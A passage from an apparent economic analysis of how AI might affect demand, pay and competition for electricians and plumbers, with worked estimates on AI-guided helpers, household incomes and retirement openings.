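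### Less skilled workers with AI guidance

AI could weaken the protection that long training gives electricians against new competitors. Suppose a helper wears a camera and an earpiece. The AI identifies the model of consumer unit, tells the helper which test to do next and explains the reading. The helper still has to do the manual work, but the AI supplies some of the knowledge that an apprentice takes years to acquire.

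Suppose a job takes an electrician four hours, and a guided helper could do three hours of that work just as quickly. Electricians earn about $30 an hour, and construction labourers and helpers about $22, based on annual pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Using the helper cuts the labour cost from about $120 to $96. If customers then order a quarter more jobs, electricians' total hours still fall by about 70%, because each job needs only one hour of an electrician's time.

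That example is generous to the AI. An electrician with twenty years' experience may notice a scorched cable while doing something else, but a helper may not think to point the camera at it. The helper might also work more slowly or make dangerous mistakes, and state rules would still require a licensed electrician to supervise. If the state allowed it, a contractor could more easily use AI to let one electrician supervise several apprentices.

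The bureau's exposure categories are little help in judging this possibility, because they don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that makes one more productive. They also treat each task separately, although an electrician often learns what to test next while working on something else. For now the clearest savings are in paperwork. Nordqvist notes that software can answer a customer's enquiry, suggest causes for a leak, prepare a quote and book the visit. This would help self-employed plumbers who do all these tasks in the evenings.

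Customers can use the same guidance. Someone who has lost an office job has more time and less money, and may replace a tap cartridge themselves by following instructions on a phone. Plumbers would lose some of their easiest jobs this way, though they might gain a few when these repairs go wrong and cause floods.

### Household incomes and building work

Office workers are also customers. If households with office workers pay for half of all domestic electrical and plumbing work, a 20% fall in those households' incomes would reduce demand by 10%, assuming they cut this spending in proportion. With 10% more workers and an elasticity of 1, pay would then fall by 18%.

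Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Osmonbekov that the current slump in homebuilding is mostly due to high mortgage rates and house prices that are high relative to incomes. He doubts that competition from data centres is the only cause.

Repairs are harder to postpone than new bathrooms. A family with a burst pipe will pay someone to stop the water even if nobody has a job, though it may choose a patch instead of new pipework. Plumbers who mainly do emergency repairs would therefore lose less work than those who fit bathrooms. Self-employed electricians are more exposed than most because they often work on new homes.

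AI could also make the country much richer. In Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario, pay for physical work more than doubles. Electricians who work in houses would share in these gains only if enough of the new income reached ordinary households, for example through taxes and benefits or jobs that AI hadn't taken. If the owners of AI companies spent most of the new income on more data centres and factories, industrial electricians would gain far more.

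### Can retirements absorb the newcomers?

People who recommend the trades often reply that so many older workers are retiring that there will be room for everyone. The bureau projects about 72,700 openings a year for electricians and 42,000 for plumbers. Only about 11,000 of these 114,700 openings come from growth, and the other 103,700 come from people retiring or moving to another occupation.

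Most of those openings will go to young people who would have joined anyway. According to Randstad's figures, 102 workers leave the skilled trades for every 100 young people who enter. If that ratio holds for electricians and plumbers, young entrants fall short of replacing leavers by about 2,000 a year. Including growth, the trades could take about 13,000 older career changers a year, enough for the 7,500 in the modest case above. At 13,000 a year, they would take more than 40 years to absorb 580,000.

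The number of openings could also shrink just as more people apply. Some electricians leave each year for other occupations, including office jobs that AI may take over. Others may put off retirement because a spouse has lost an office job. If a fifth fewer electricians and plumbers left each year, there would be about 21,000 fewer openings, which is more than the 13,000 places available to career changers.
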